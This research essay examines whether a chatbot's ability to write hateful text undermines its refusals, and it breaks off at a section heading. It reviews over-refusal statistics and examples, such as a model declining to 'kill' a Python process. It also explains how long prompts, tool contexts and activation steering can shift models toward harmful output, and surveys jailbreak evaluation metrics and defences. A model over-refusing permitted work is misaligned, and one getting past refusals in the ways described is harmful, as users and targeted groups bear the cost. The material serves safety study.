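# Does a language model's ability to write harmful text undermine its refusals?

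## What do ability, refusal and reliability mean here?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Much of that text comes from the web, where people insult, threaten and demean one another, so the model generally learns to write hateful and abusive passages too. Companies that build chatbots on such models therefore train them to refuse some requests instead of fulfilling them. Researchers are still studying how much of the ability this training removes and how much it only holds back.

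Suppose a chatbot declines a user's request for a racist tirade, but the same model without its safety training would have written a fluent one. Does this make the refusal less trustworthy? It might, because different wording, an unusual context or bad luck could bring out anything the model is able to write. On the other hand, knowing every slur in the language doesn't make a content moderator more likely to use them against people, and a moderator who knew none of them would do the job badly. Both arguments confuse what a model can do, what it will do and what it can tell apart, and they are hard to judge until these are separated.

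### What a model can do with harmful text

Generation ability, or ability for short, is what a model can produce when nothing stops it, whether or not it normally would. Developers can observe it fairly directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards that exists during training. Outsiders who have only the finished chatbot can't easily tell whether a model that never writes tirades is holding back or is just bad at them.

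Willingness is the tendency to attempt what the user asks. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to grade answers to forbidden requests, treats willingness and capability as separate conditions, both of which a model must meet to give useful harmful help. A small model may be willing but write a useless answer. Refusal is the visible act of declining. It is evidence of unwillingness, but an unwilling model may instead change the subject or write something milder than the user wanted.

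Recognition means correctly judging whether a text or request is harmful or biased. Researchers call it detection when they test it with a yes-or-no question. Explaining why a text is harmful requires more, such as naming the group it attacks and the stereotype it relies on. A model could answer the yes-or-no question correctly just by spotting a slur, yet explain the harm very poorly.

Having one of these capacities doesn't guarantee having the others. A simple classifier that flags abusive comments on a news site can recognise some abuse but cannot write a sentence. The capacities are harder to separate in chatbots, which have all of them. However, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that disabling a tiny share of a chatbot's internal settings sharply reduced its harmful answers, while it could still recognise,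 refuse and explain harmful requests.

### Hateful, toxic, offensive and biased text

Definitions of hate speech differ in detail but agree on its target. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of labelled posts in African languages, defines it as public speech that expresses hate or encourages violence towards a person or group because of race, religion, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation or a similar characteristic. Its definition of abusive and offensive language covers swearing, name-calling and profanity, which may upset people because they are rude or insulting. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of research on automatic detection, distinguishes abusive language, which has a strong element of intent, from offensive language, which is the broader class, and places hate speech within both.

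"Toxic" is a looser word, and its usual meaning comes from Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017 to score comments for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object to the part about people leaving. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds, so toxic text evidently keeps some readers on a site as well as driving others away.

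Bias is mostly a property of many outputs taken together. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of harmful content and language models, defines biased content as systematic, skewed disparities in a model's output, such as unfair representation of groups. For example, a thousand stories that all feature a male surgeon and a female nurse show a bias, even if each story is polite and unremarkable by itself. Explicit bias means agreeing with a stated stereotype, and implicit bias means favouring a stereotype in a task that does not name it. A model can pass tests for one and fail tests for the other.

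The racist tirade is hateful, offensive and toxic, and it is also evidence of bias if the model writes it more readily about one group than about another. Calling someone an idiot for a bad essay is toxic and offensive but not hateful. Hate speech can also contain no abusive words. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) gives the example of a post saying that people of a certain religion should not be allowed inside. The same survey notes that one study may label posts as hate speech that another labels as merely abusive, so the boundaries between these categories depend partly on who defines them.

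"Harmful" is broader than all of these. Souly and colleagues' collection of forbidden requests has six categories, and only one covers hate, harassment and discrimination. The others include violence, disinformation and illegal goods. Much of the evidence on refusal comes from requests for dangerous instructions. Writing instructions that work takes specialised knowledge, whereas writing a tirade takes little beyond fluency and familiarity with prejudice, so a result about malware may not apply to hate speech.

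### How a model comes to have these capacities

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. Developers compare its prediction with the real word and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the next prediction slightly better. Anthropic lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets and text from other models among its training material, and says that it cleans and filters the data. The result is called a base model. The training text includes abuse, but also objections to abuse, moderation rules and histories of racism, so this stage probably supplies most of what the model needs to write a tirade, recognise one and explain what is wrong with it.

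The base model has not been trained to do what a user asks. Given a request for a poem, it may continue with more requests, as if completing a page of school exercises. Instruction training corrects this with many examples of requests and suitable answers. Safety training then teaches the model which requests to decline, through examples of refusals or ratings that favour a refusal over a harmful answer. Developers often mix the two, but the order is still a useful guide, since ability mostly comes early and refusal mostly comes late. Over-refusal, which means declining an acceptable request, can also appear at the late stage, for instance when a model learns to decline anything that mentions race.

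### Looking inside a model

Some of the evidence comes from inside models rather than from their answers. As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called the model's activation at that layer. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but a simplified example can use two. If harmful requests give (3, 1) on average and harmless requests give (1, 1), the averages differ only in the first number, and the line from one average to the other is a direction along which harmfulness varies. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, compute directions by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's and scaling the difference to length one. In the example, the direction is (1, 0).

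Steering means changing an activation along such a direction while the model runs. If a new request has the activation (2.5, 4), removing the harmfulness direction leaves (0, 4), and adding two units of it gives (4.5, 4). Removal replaces the activation x with x − (x·r)r, where r is the direction and x·r is the amount of it that x contains. If the model refuses less after the removal, the direction contributes to refusal. Being able to read harmfulness off the activations would not establish that, because a model may carry information that it does not use.

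Pruning a model means setting chosen weights to zero. Suppose one small unit of a model computes 0.5 times one input plus 2 times another. Changing the 2 to zero removes the second input's effect on that unit, whatever text the model reads. If a pruned model no longer writes insults but does arithmetic as well as before, the pruned weights mattered for insults. But writing insults might be the more fragile skill and break first under any damage, so this result alone doesn't show that the model keeps insults and arithmetic in separate places. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which pruning some weights damages insults but spares arithmetic, and pruning others does the reverse.

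### Measures, and how each of them misleads

The easiest measure to run is a keyword-based refusal rate. A program counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list, such as "I cannot help with", and as compliance if it does not. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to an older open model, Llama 2-7B-Chat, 100 times each. By the keyword test, the model complied with every request at least once. When a second language model graded the responses for specific and convincing content, the figure was 50%, and the researchers' own informal reading put it at about 42%. Some of the supposed compliance was incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. In another of their test conditions, the keyword test counted 144 successes in 150 cases, while the stricter grading counted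 4. Of 50 final responses that they reread from one model, 31 only restated the request. The same mistake can occur in experiments that tamper with weights because, as Orgad and colleagues observed, a model that can neither refuse nor comply often produces gibberish. The test can also make the opposite error, counting a response as a refusal when it opens with an apology and then provides the requested text.

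The stricter grading follows the StrongREJECT score of Souly and colleagues, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and usefully a response fulfils a harmful request. A language model acting as judge decides whether the response is a refusal and grades how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both grades to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

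where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response with grades of 4 and 3 scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. Against the ratings that five human labellers gave to 1,361 responses, keyword matching was too high by 0.48 on average and the StrongREJECT score by 0.01, so it is much the better measure of harm done. It has a drawback for the question of the tirade, however. A refusal scores 0, and so does drivel. A low score may mean that the model will not help or that it cannot, and a study that wants to relate ability to refusal has to report the two separately.

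Automatic toxicity scores rate a text without reference to any request. Many older studies rely on them, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's Perspective API. Its scores depend heavily on surface features. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, while hate that relies on background knowledge and avoids slurs tends to go undetected. A Hindi term of abuse scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the underlying model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A language model can therefore seem less toxic in a later paper only because the scoring changed. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026, after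 which nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements.

Studies usually measure recognition by detection accuracy, the share of yes-or-no questions about harmfulness that the model answers correctly. If 90 of 100 test texts are harmless, a model that always answers "no" is 90% accurate without recognising any harmful text. Balanced test sets fix this problem, but accuracy still depends on who labelled the texts, because "correct" means agreeing with their labels. A model that follows one study's definition of hate speech will score lower on a test that uses a different definition.

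The over-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that a model declines. A low rate alone doesn't show that a model is careful, because a model that does whatever anyone asks has a rate of zero. Anthropic therefore tests harmful and benign requests separately. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models had. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the company's earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an over-refusal rate of 0.06% and harmless responses to 97.84% of requests that broke the rules. Those overall figures don't show that the model failed more than a quarter of the time in one category, illegal and controlled substances.

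### Reliability as a probability

All of these measures are often applied to only one response per request, which may be unrepresentative. Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, so they may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each at varying randomness settings, and had another model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because they include shifts from refusal to a cautious partial answer and because some label changes came from the labelling model rather than the model being tested. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable and those to requests about self-harm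 the most stable, which suggests that models are inconsistent mainly where the line between acceptable and harmful is unclear.

It is better to treat reliability as a probability. For a request x, let p(x) be the chance that the model does the harmful thing in one randomly sampled response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and they found many requests for which it is small but not zero. Refusal is reliable to the extent that p(x) stays very low across rewordings, repeated samples, contexts and deliberate pressure.

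Small probabilities add up. If every attempt fails with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all end in refusal is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. At 100 attempts it is under 10%, so a developer who ran a test of that size would most likely see no failures and might think the model was safe. At 5,000 attempts it is over 99%. Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of requests, but Jones and colleagues point out that widely used models process billions a day.

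Independence and a single value of p are both assumptions, though. Attempts are independent if the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of the next. This is roughly true when the same request is sent in separate new conversations with the same settings. It fails within a single conversation, where the model's earlier replies become part of the text it continues, and when a user studies each refusal before rewording the request.

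p(x) also differs between requests, which an average does not show. Suppose two imaginary models each fail on 0.1% of attempts, averaged over the same 1,000 requests. The first has p(x) = 0.001 for every request, while the second always fails on one request and never on the other 999. Someone who sends each request once has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure from the first model and is certain to see one from the second. Someone who picks one request at random and sends it 1,000 times has the same 63% chance with the first model, but a 0.1% chance with the second.

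Real models lie somewhere in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from repeated attempts to get harmful answers to 159 requests. For each request, the chance of seeing no failure in k attempts fell exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the requests, it fell for most models only as a power law, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. The paper proves that this happens when the distribution of p(x) over requests follows a power law near zero, which means that enough requests have extremely low but non-zero failure rates to keep the average from falling faster. Llama 3 8B had no such power-law tail and failed on every request within the attempts allowed.

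Context can change p(x) much more than chance does. Rodríguez and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of harmful requests in ordinary conversation, but 9.6% of the same requests when it had software tools and an instruction to use them. In both settings, they could still easily read information about harmfulness from the activations of the models they tested, so the failure seems to occur between representing harm and acting on that information. A model's refusal rate in chat is therefore a poor guide to its refusal rate as an agent.

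Deliberate pressure is the hardest condition to quantify. Jones and colleagues found that the largest p(x) in a set of requests grows predictably with the size of the set, and used this to estimate the risk at 90,000 requests from a sample of 900. Of their forecasts about misuse, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method assumes that later requests come from the same source as earlier ones. Someone determined to get the tirade, who changes approach after every refusal, does not fit that assumption, and their chance of success depends on the largest p(x) they can find.

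## Can refusal ever be guaranteed while the ability remains?

A guarantee of refusal has to keep p(x), the probability of harmful output, low for every possible prompt x. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a guarantee is impossible under certain conditions, because some prompt will make the model misbehave almost all the time, however rarely it misbehaves to begin with. The paper's framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, is the strongest argument that keeping an ability undermines refusal. The mathematics is fairly short, but it is harder to decide whether its conditions hold for real models.

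### A score and a mixture

The framework starts with a behaviour score B(s) for every sentence s, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. Each kind of behaviour has its own score, so a sentence may do well on politeness and badly on honesty. The expected score after a prompt x is the average over everything the model might write next, weighted by probability:

B(x) = Σ P(s | x) · B(s), summed over all sentences s.

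Suppose a user asks for the racist tirade, and the model refuses with probability 0.99 (score +1) and writes an insult with probability 0.01 (score −1). The expected score is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98.

Wolf and colleagues then write the model as a mixture. A base model learns from many sources, some civil and some abusive, and its probability for a text is roughly a weighted sum of the probabilities that these sources would give it. Grouping the sources into two gives

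P(text) = α · P₋(text) + (1 − α) · P₊(text),

where P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one and α is the weight on P₋. It is as if someone drew one of two writers by lot, an abusive one with probability α and a civil one otherwise, and the chosen writer then wrote the whole text. Safety training makes α smaller. Because there is only one draw, the beginning of a text is evidence about who is writing the rest.

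### How a prompt shifts the mixture

A contemptuous opening sentence is more likely to come from the abusive writer, so a reader who sees one should raise the odds that the abusive writer is at work. The mixture follows the same arithmetic, which is Bayes' rule:

odds on P₋ after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(x) / P₊(x).

The natural logarithm of the last ratio is a sum with one term per sentence. A sentence adds 1 to this sum, or one natural-log unit of evidence, if it is e (about 2.72) times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, given the text before it.

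Let α be 0.0001, so the odds start at 1 to 9,999. Ten sentences that each add one unit of evidence together multiply the odds by e^10, or about 22,026. The odds are then about 2.2 to 1, which is a probability of 2.2 / 3.2, or about 0.69.

| Sentences in the prompt | Probability of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 0.997 |

Most of the change happens within a few sentences, so testing only prompts of five sentences or fewer would make the model seem fairly safe. If α is exactly zero, the odds start at zero and stay there no matter how much the prompt multiplies them.

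Refusals are typical of P₊, so a refusal early in a conversation lowers the odds on P₋ for the rest of it. Wolf and colleagues prove that a user then needs extra text to shift the model toward P₋, roughly in proportion to the length of the model's replies. The same holds for the fixed instructions that a developer puts before every conversation, but in their experiment a default instruction of this kind delayed the shift by only about one sentence.

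### The theorem

The theorem has three conditions. The weight α must be above zero. The expected score of P₋ must stay at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. Finally, P₋ must be "β-distinguishable" from P₊, which means that in text written by P₋ each new sentence supplies, on average, more than β units of evidence for P₋, however long the text already is. Then for any small ε above zero there is a prompt after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than about

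(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

The proof starts with all the texts of n sentences that P₋ could write. Their average evidence for P₋ is more than βn, so at least one of them must supply more than βn units. With that text as the prompt, the weight left on P₊ is at most (1 − α)/α × e^(−βn). Scores run from −1 to +1, so the model's expected score differs from that of P₋ by at most twice this weight. The difference shrinks towards zero as n grows, and solving for the n that brings it below ε gives the formula, which slightly overstates the n needed.

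With α = 0.0001, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of 9.2 + 2.3 + 1.4, or about 13 sentences. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, training that makes the ill-behaved component a million times rarer adds only 14 sentences. Doubling β halves the length.

Sampling several replies and keeping the best one helps surprisingly little. In the example, after ten sentences of evidence, a perfect judge choosing among ten replies would cut the chance of a bad reply from 0.69 to 0.024, because all ten would have to be bad. About two and a half more sentences would raise that chance back to 0.69, even with the judge.

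### Is a positive probability enough?

Wolf and colleagues summarise their result as covering any behaviour that a model has a finite probability of showing. That would include nearly everything, because ordinary language models assign every word in their vocabulary a probability above zero at every step, and so assign some probability to every string, including harmful text. Some sampling methods discard the least likely words, but which words those are depends partly on the prompt.

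The summary is broader than the theorem, though. A model might have a one-in-a-million chance of writing an insult at each sentence, regardless of what came before. Whole pages of insults would then have a positive probability, but no prompt could make the next insult more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no component with a fixed positive weight α that writes only insults. If it did, its probability of writing n insults in a row could never fall below α, but that probability is 10^(−6n), which falls towards zero as n grows.

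Because real models accept only a limited amount of text, some small enough α always exists. But for the imaginary model, this α is so small that the formula gives a prompt longer than the model can accept. The condition that α is above zero is therefore almost always met and means little by itself. The argument depends on the sizes of α and β, where β measures how strongly the context moves the model.

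In an intermediate case, context matters but its total effect is limited. Suppose each further sentence supplies less evidence than the one before, and the total never exceeds five units. With α = 0.0001, the probability of the ill-behaved component then never rises above 1.5%, and with α = 10^(−8) it stays below two in a million. This model could still write the tirade, so ability and guaranteed refusal are compatible in principle, provided that the evidence a prompt can supply is limited and training makes α small enough relative to that limit.

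It is not obvious that anyone could build a useful model whose refusals are guaranteed. Millière (2023) argues in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that models are vulnerable because of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, which is also what makes them so versatile. A model that ignored its context could not be persuaded to drop a refusal, but it would be useless. This is a good argument against making a model insensitive to context in general, but a weaker one against selective insensitivity, which the mathematics does not rule out. Context could still get a selectively insensitive model to turn English into French or prose into verse, but would have only a limited effect on its refusals.

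### Do real models behave like mixtures?

Wolf and colleagues estimated α and β for an older open chatbot, Llama 2 13B. Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so the researchers trained a copy on statements that showed an unwanted trait and used it as a stand-in for P₋. For traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimated that α was between about 10^(−13) and 10^(−8) (ln(1/α) between 18 and 30) and that β was between 5 and 20. For disagreeableness, the estimates implied that the model would start showing the trait after about three sentences, and it did so at roughly that point.

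In the same experiments, β was about five times as high for the chatbot as for its base model. The researchers conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out. The evidence for this is thin, because the experiments covered only two traits and one family of models, and used a stand-in that may differ from any real component. The scores also apply to single sentences, and one disagreeable sentence does not mean the model will go on to write a long hostile passage.

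Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the idea of context as evidence more directly. They trained small models on artificial text from five known sources, so they knew the true mixture. From Bayes' rule, they derived a formula for how a model's predictions improve as it sees more examples from one source. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, the formula predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, against 0.062 to 0.114 for three formulas not based on Bayes' rule. On seven real chatbots, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all four formulas did about equally well. Arora and colleagues therefore call the Bayesian account compatible with how the models behave, but do not claim to have proved it. In the artificial setting, all four formulas also fitted less well the longer the researchers trained the models to prefer one source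 over the others. Real safety training often works in a similar way.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism, in contexts that held up to 128 answers typical of the trait. They modelled the log-odds of an answer that fitted the trait as

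b + c · N^(1−d),

where N is the number of answers in the context, b is the starting point and c and d are constants that they fitted to the data. The starting point b corresponds to ln(α/(1 − α)) in the mixture. Predictions for data left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual behaviour at 0.98, which is strong support for the mixture, at least for average behaviour on questions with two possible answers.

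The exponent is below one, so later evidence counts for less than earlier evidence, whereas the main theorem assumes a constant minimum β per sentence. If the total evidence after n sentences is √n units instead of n, the worked example passes even odds after about 85 sentences instead of 10. Wolf and colleagues also prove that the conclusion holds when the evidence per sentence fades, as long as the total still grows without limit. Whether it does so in real models is unknown, and 128 answers are too few to show whether the total keeps growing slowly or levels off.

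Wolf and colleagues left steering out of their theorem and saw it as a promising alternative. But Bigelow and colleagues found that, within a moderate range of strengths, steering added a constant to the log-odds. This has the same effect as changing α, so steering a model towards refusal would make the necessary prompt longer without ruling it out.

### A second proof, with a different weak point

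Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without a mixture. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous topic, and a query, the wording around it. The concept determines which responses are possible at all, and the query changes only how likely each one is. They assume that safety training leaves the harmful responses possible, and they have a good reason. The standard method rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier version. The best solution to that trade-off has the form

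new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. However low the reward for a response, this factor is never zero, so training of this kind can make a tirade very unlikely but cannot make it impossible. Filtering the training data is an attempt to remove the ability at an earlier stage.

Su and colleagues then derive a minimum probability that an adversary succeeds. This minimum is high when a topic has many more harmful responses than safe ones and when rewording a prompt can change the model's output substantially. They call failure unavoidable, but their result requires that training has not concentrated the model's output too tightly in the safest region. If it has, the minimum falls to zero or below and is uninformative. The proof therefore applies to models whose safety training worked only moderately well, and it does not establish how well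 the training worked, which a developer would want to know.

### Finding the prompt, and changing the rules

Both proofs show that a bad prompt exists, but not that anyone will find it. Users have no access to P₋. Wolf and colleagues prove, under an extra condition on how much the evidence varies, that most sufficiently long texts generated by P₋ would work as bad prompts, but such prompts may still be a tiny share of what people type. The theorem is about the largest p(x), so a model could satisfy all its conditions and still fail on only one ordinary request in a billion.

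The simplest solution is to limit prompt length. Wolf and colleagues mention this as a possible guardrail, since the prompt needed to cause failure gets longer as α gets smaller. But a developer can't use their formula to choose a safe limit, because it gives a length at which some prompt is certain to work, and shorter prompts may also work. A safe limit requires an upper bound on the evidence that any one sentence can supply, and nobody has established one for a real model. If the estimate of three sentences is even roughly right, the limit would also be too short for most uses of chatbots, which now accept whole books.

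Choosing the best of ten replies still means sending one of them, but a separate filter that checks the model's output can block all ten. The system as a whole then refuses even if the model does not, and its reliability depends on how well the filter recognizes harm. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) construct models for which, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. They admit that these models are contrived. They also prove that filtering outputs can be infeasible, but only where harm is hard to judge, and they note that a filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. The racist tirade is mostly an easy case. Their example of a hard one is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly recommending the exclusion of certain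 clients, which is closer to implicit bias than to hate speech.

Some defences have a formal guarantee, but it depends on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes as the first with a certificate of this kind, runs a model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the outcomes. Its certificate rests on the assumption that a harmful prompt stops working once enough of its characters change, which the 2025 paper relaxes to "probably stops working". This may suit strings of characters that fail when slightly altered. But a paragraph of ordinary sentences keeps its meaning after a few typing errors, so the certificate offers little protection against the prompts in Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

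### Precondition or cause?

A model that cannot write a tirade will not produce one, even if it refuses badly or not at all. Refusal can fail to prevent harmful text only if the model is able to write it. The theorem makes this precise. No prompt can elicit the harmful text when α is zero, but some prompt can when α is above zero and the other conditions hold.

A greater ability to write harmful text does not necessarily bring more failures to refuse. Only people who know a secret can leak it, but how well they know it explains little about which of them do. Likewise, two models may be equally good at writing racist abuse while one has an α of 10^(−4) and the other an α of 10^(−12). If β is the same, the second needs a prompt nearly three times as long to reach even odds. The length formula does not include the skill of P₋, so a more eloquent P₋ makes each failure worse without necessarily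 making failure easier to bring about.

Skill could still matter indirectly, through α and β. If a model writes fluent, recognisable hate speech, its ill-behaved component may stand out more from the rest, which would raise β and shorten the prompt. But a model that represents hate speech clearly may also give safety training a better target, which would lower α. The theorem takes both numbers as given, so only experiments can show which effect is larger.

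## Do models that can write worse text refuse less?

If ability tends to weaken refusal, the models that write the most skilful abuse should also refuse it least reliably. Researchers have compared dozens of models on harmful requests, but most of these comparisons counted refusals or harmful answers, and hardly any measured ability. These comparisons therefore can't be used to distinguish a model that holds back from one that writes badly.

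### Refusing often and refusing well

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) sent prompts from four public test sets to 21 open models and collected more than 7 million responses. A language model sorted the responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. They used these labels to calculate each model's over-refusal rate and its harmful compliance rate, which is the share of toxic prompts it answered with unsafe text, but they did not measure the models' ability to write harmful text.

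The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that all the models fell on a straight line. The p-value means that, if the rates were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero 89% of the time. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, though the paper's full table lists Mistral-7B at 0.04%.

The table shows five of the models. The OR-Bench test set consists mostly of harmless requests that look dangerous, and ToxiGen is a collection of hateful and harmless statements about groups of people.

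| Model | Over-refusal (OR-Bench) | Harmful compliance (OR-Bench) | Harmful compliance (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 4.22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 0.05% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.22% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B rarely made either mistake. A model can therefore refuse often without reliably telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Single words seem to trigger some refusals. Llama-2 would not explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. A model that reacts to single words will refuse many harmless requests and may miss a harmful one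 that avoids those words.

The correlation is less reliable than it looks because it depends heavily on Airavata, one of the 22 models in the full OR-Bench results. It is about −0.02 with Airavata and about −0.38 without it. Even −0.38 could be chance in a sample this small (p is about 0.09), but there may be a modest tendency for models that over-refuse to comply less with harmful requests. Measurement error could also hide a relationship, because noisy scores usually pull a correlation towards zero. Scores from two judge models correlated closely for over-refusal (r = 0.990) but only weakly for harmful compliance (r = 0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%.

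The figures show only a minimum for each model's ability to write unsafe text. DeepSeek-R1-7B's 29.71% proves that it can write such text, but Llama-3-8B's 0.30% does not prove that it can't, and Llama-3-8B may be the better writer of the two.

Models from the same family also behaved alike. Over-refusal on ToxiGen stayed fairly high from Llama-2-7B (6.62%) to Llama-3.1-8B (8.61%), while harmful compliance stayed near zero. Over-refusal stayed low across successive Qwen models. Al Hasan and Biswas take this as a sign that safety training matters more than size or architecture. That is plausible, but the differences between the two families were not statistically significant, and models from one developer probably also share much of their training text. The resemblance also means that the 21 models provide less independent evidence than 21 unrelated models would.

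There was little harmful output to compare on hateful text, since only three models in the full table gave unsafe answers to more than 1% of ToxiGen's toxic prompts. But these rates are averages, and the results differed widely between target groups. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of the toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refused 16.32% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

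### How ability can distort the comparison

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, compared 32 models on hazardous biological requests. They recorded how often each model refused, how often its output had the right basic form, and how often the output passed all their computational screens for harm. They used the second of these as a rough measure of ability.

Refusal rate and harmful output were almost unrelated across the 32 models (rank correlation −0.05, p = 0.79), but this overall correlation combines two opposite patterns. The five models that refused more than 90% of requests produced harmful output 0.34% of the time on average, compared with 15.93% for the other 27, so near-total refusal did limit harmful output on these requests. Among the other 27, the models that refused more also produced more harmful output (rank correlation 0.47, p = 0.012).

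Refusing a request obviously does not make the answer more harmful. Quan and colleagues suggest that ability is behind both numbers, since the more able models refused some requests and produced more harmful output whenever they complied. This is confounding by capability, in which a difference in ability makes two other things appear connected. It is easier to see if harmful output is written as

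harmful output = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate when the model tries.

Suppose a weak model refuses 10% of requests and succeeds at 5% of those it attempts, while a strong model refuses 50% and succeeds at 60% of those it attempts. The weak model produces harmful output for 4.5% of requests and the strong one for 30%, even though the strong one refuses five times as often. Nine of the 27 models had low harmful output mainly because they were not very good at the task. If a later version of one of them were better at it, its harmful output would rise even if its refusal rate stayed the same.

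To separate the effects, Quan and colleagues calculated a partial rank correlation. This ranks the models on each measure and removes whatever refusal rate can predict from the rankings for ability and harm before comparing them. With A for ability, H for harmful output and R for refusal, the formula is

(r_AH − r_AR × r_HR) / √((1 − r_AR²)(1 − r_HR²)).

Ability still strongly predicted harmful output after controlling for refusal, with a partial correlation of 0.821 (p < 0.0001). But the control barely changed the correlation, which was already 0.82 without it, because refusal and harm were almost uncorrelated (r_HR = −0.05). A rank correlation also cannot represent the sudden drop in harm among the five models that refused nearly everything.

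The ability and harm scores were also not independent. Output counted as harmful only if it had the right basic form, so a model's harm score could never exceed its ability score, and some correlation was certain. Quan and colleagues point out that this limit is loose, since models with ability scores near 13% had harm scores anywhere from 0.2% to 6.3%. A more serious problem is that a refusal counted as a failure to produce the right form. Two models refused every request and so scored zero for ability, however skilled they were. The ability score therefore reflects both ability and willingness, not just what a model can produce when nothing stops it.

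The result is therefore good evidence that refusal rates alone are a poor guide to harm when the task is difficult, but it is not evidence that more able models refuse less. If anything, the models that refused some of the time had a higher average ability score (46.9%) than those that hardly refused at all (28.1%).

It also may not carry over to hateful text, which takes so little skill to write that most chatbots should have high and fairly similar success rates. If the two imaginary models above each succeeded in 95% of their attempts, the one that refused 10% of requests would produce harmful output 85.5% of the time, and the one that refused 50% would do so 47.5% of the time. Refusal would then explain nearly all of the difference. Ability would still matter for very small models that struggle to write coherently, and for harder kinds of hateful writing, such as propaganda meant to persuade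 sceptical readers.

### Tests on hateful text

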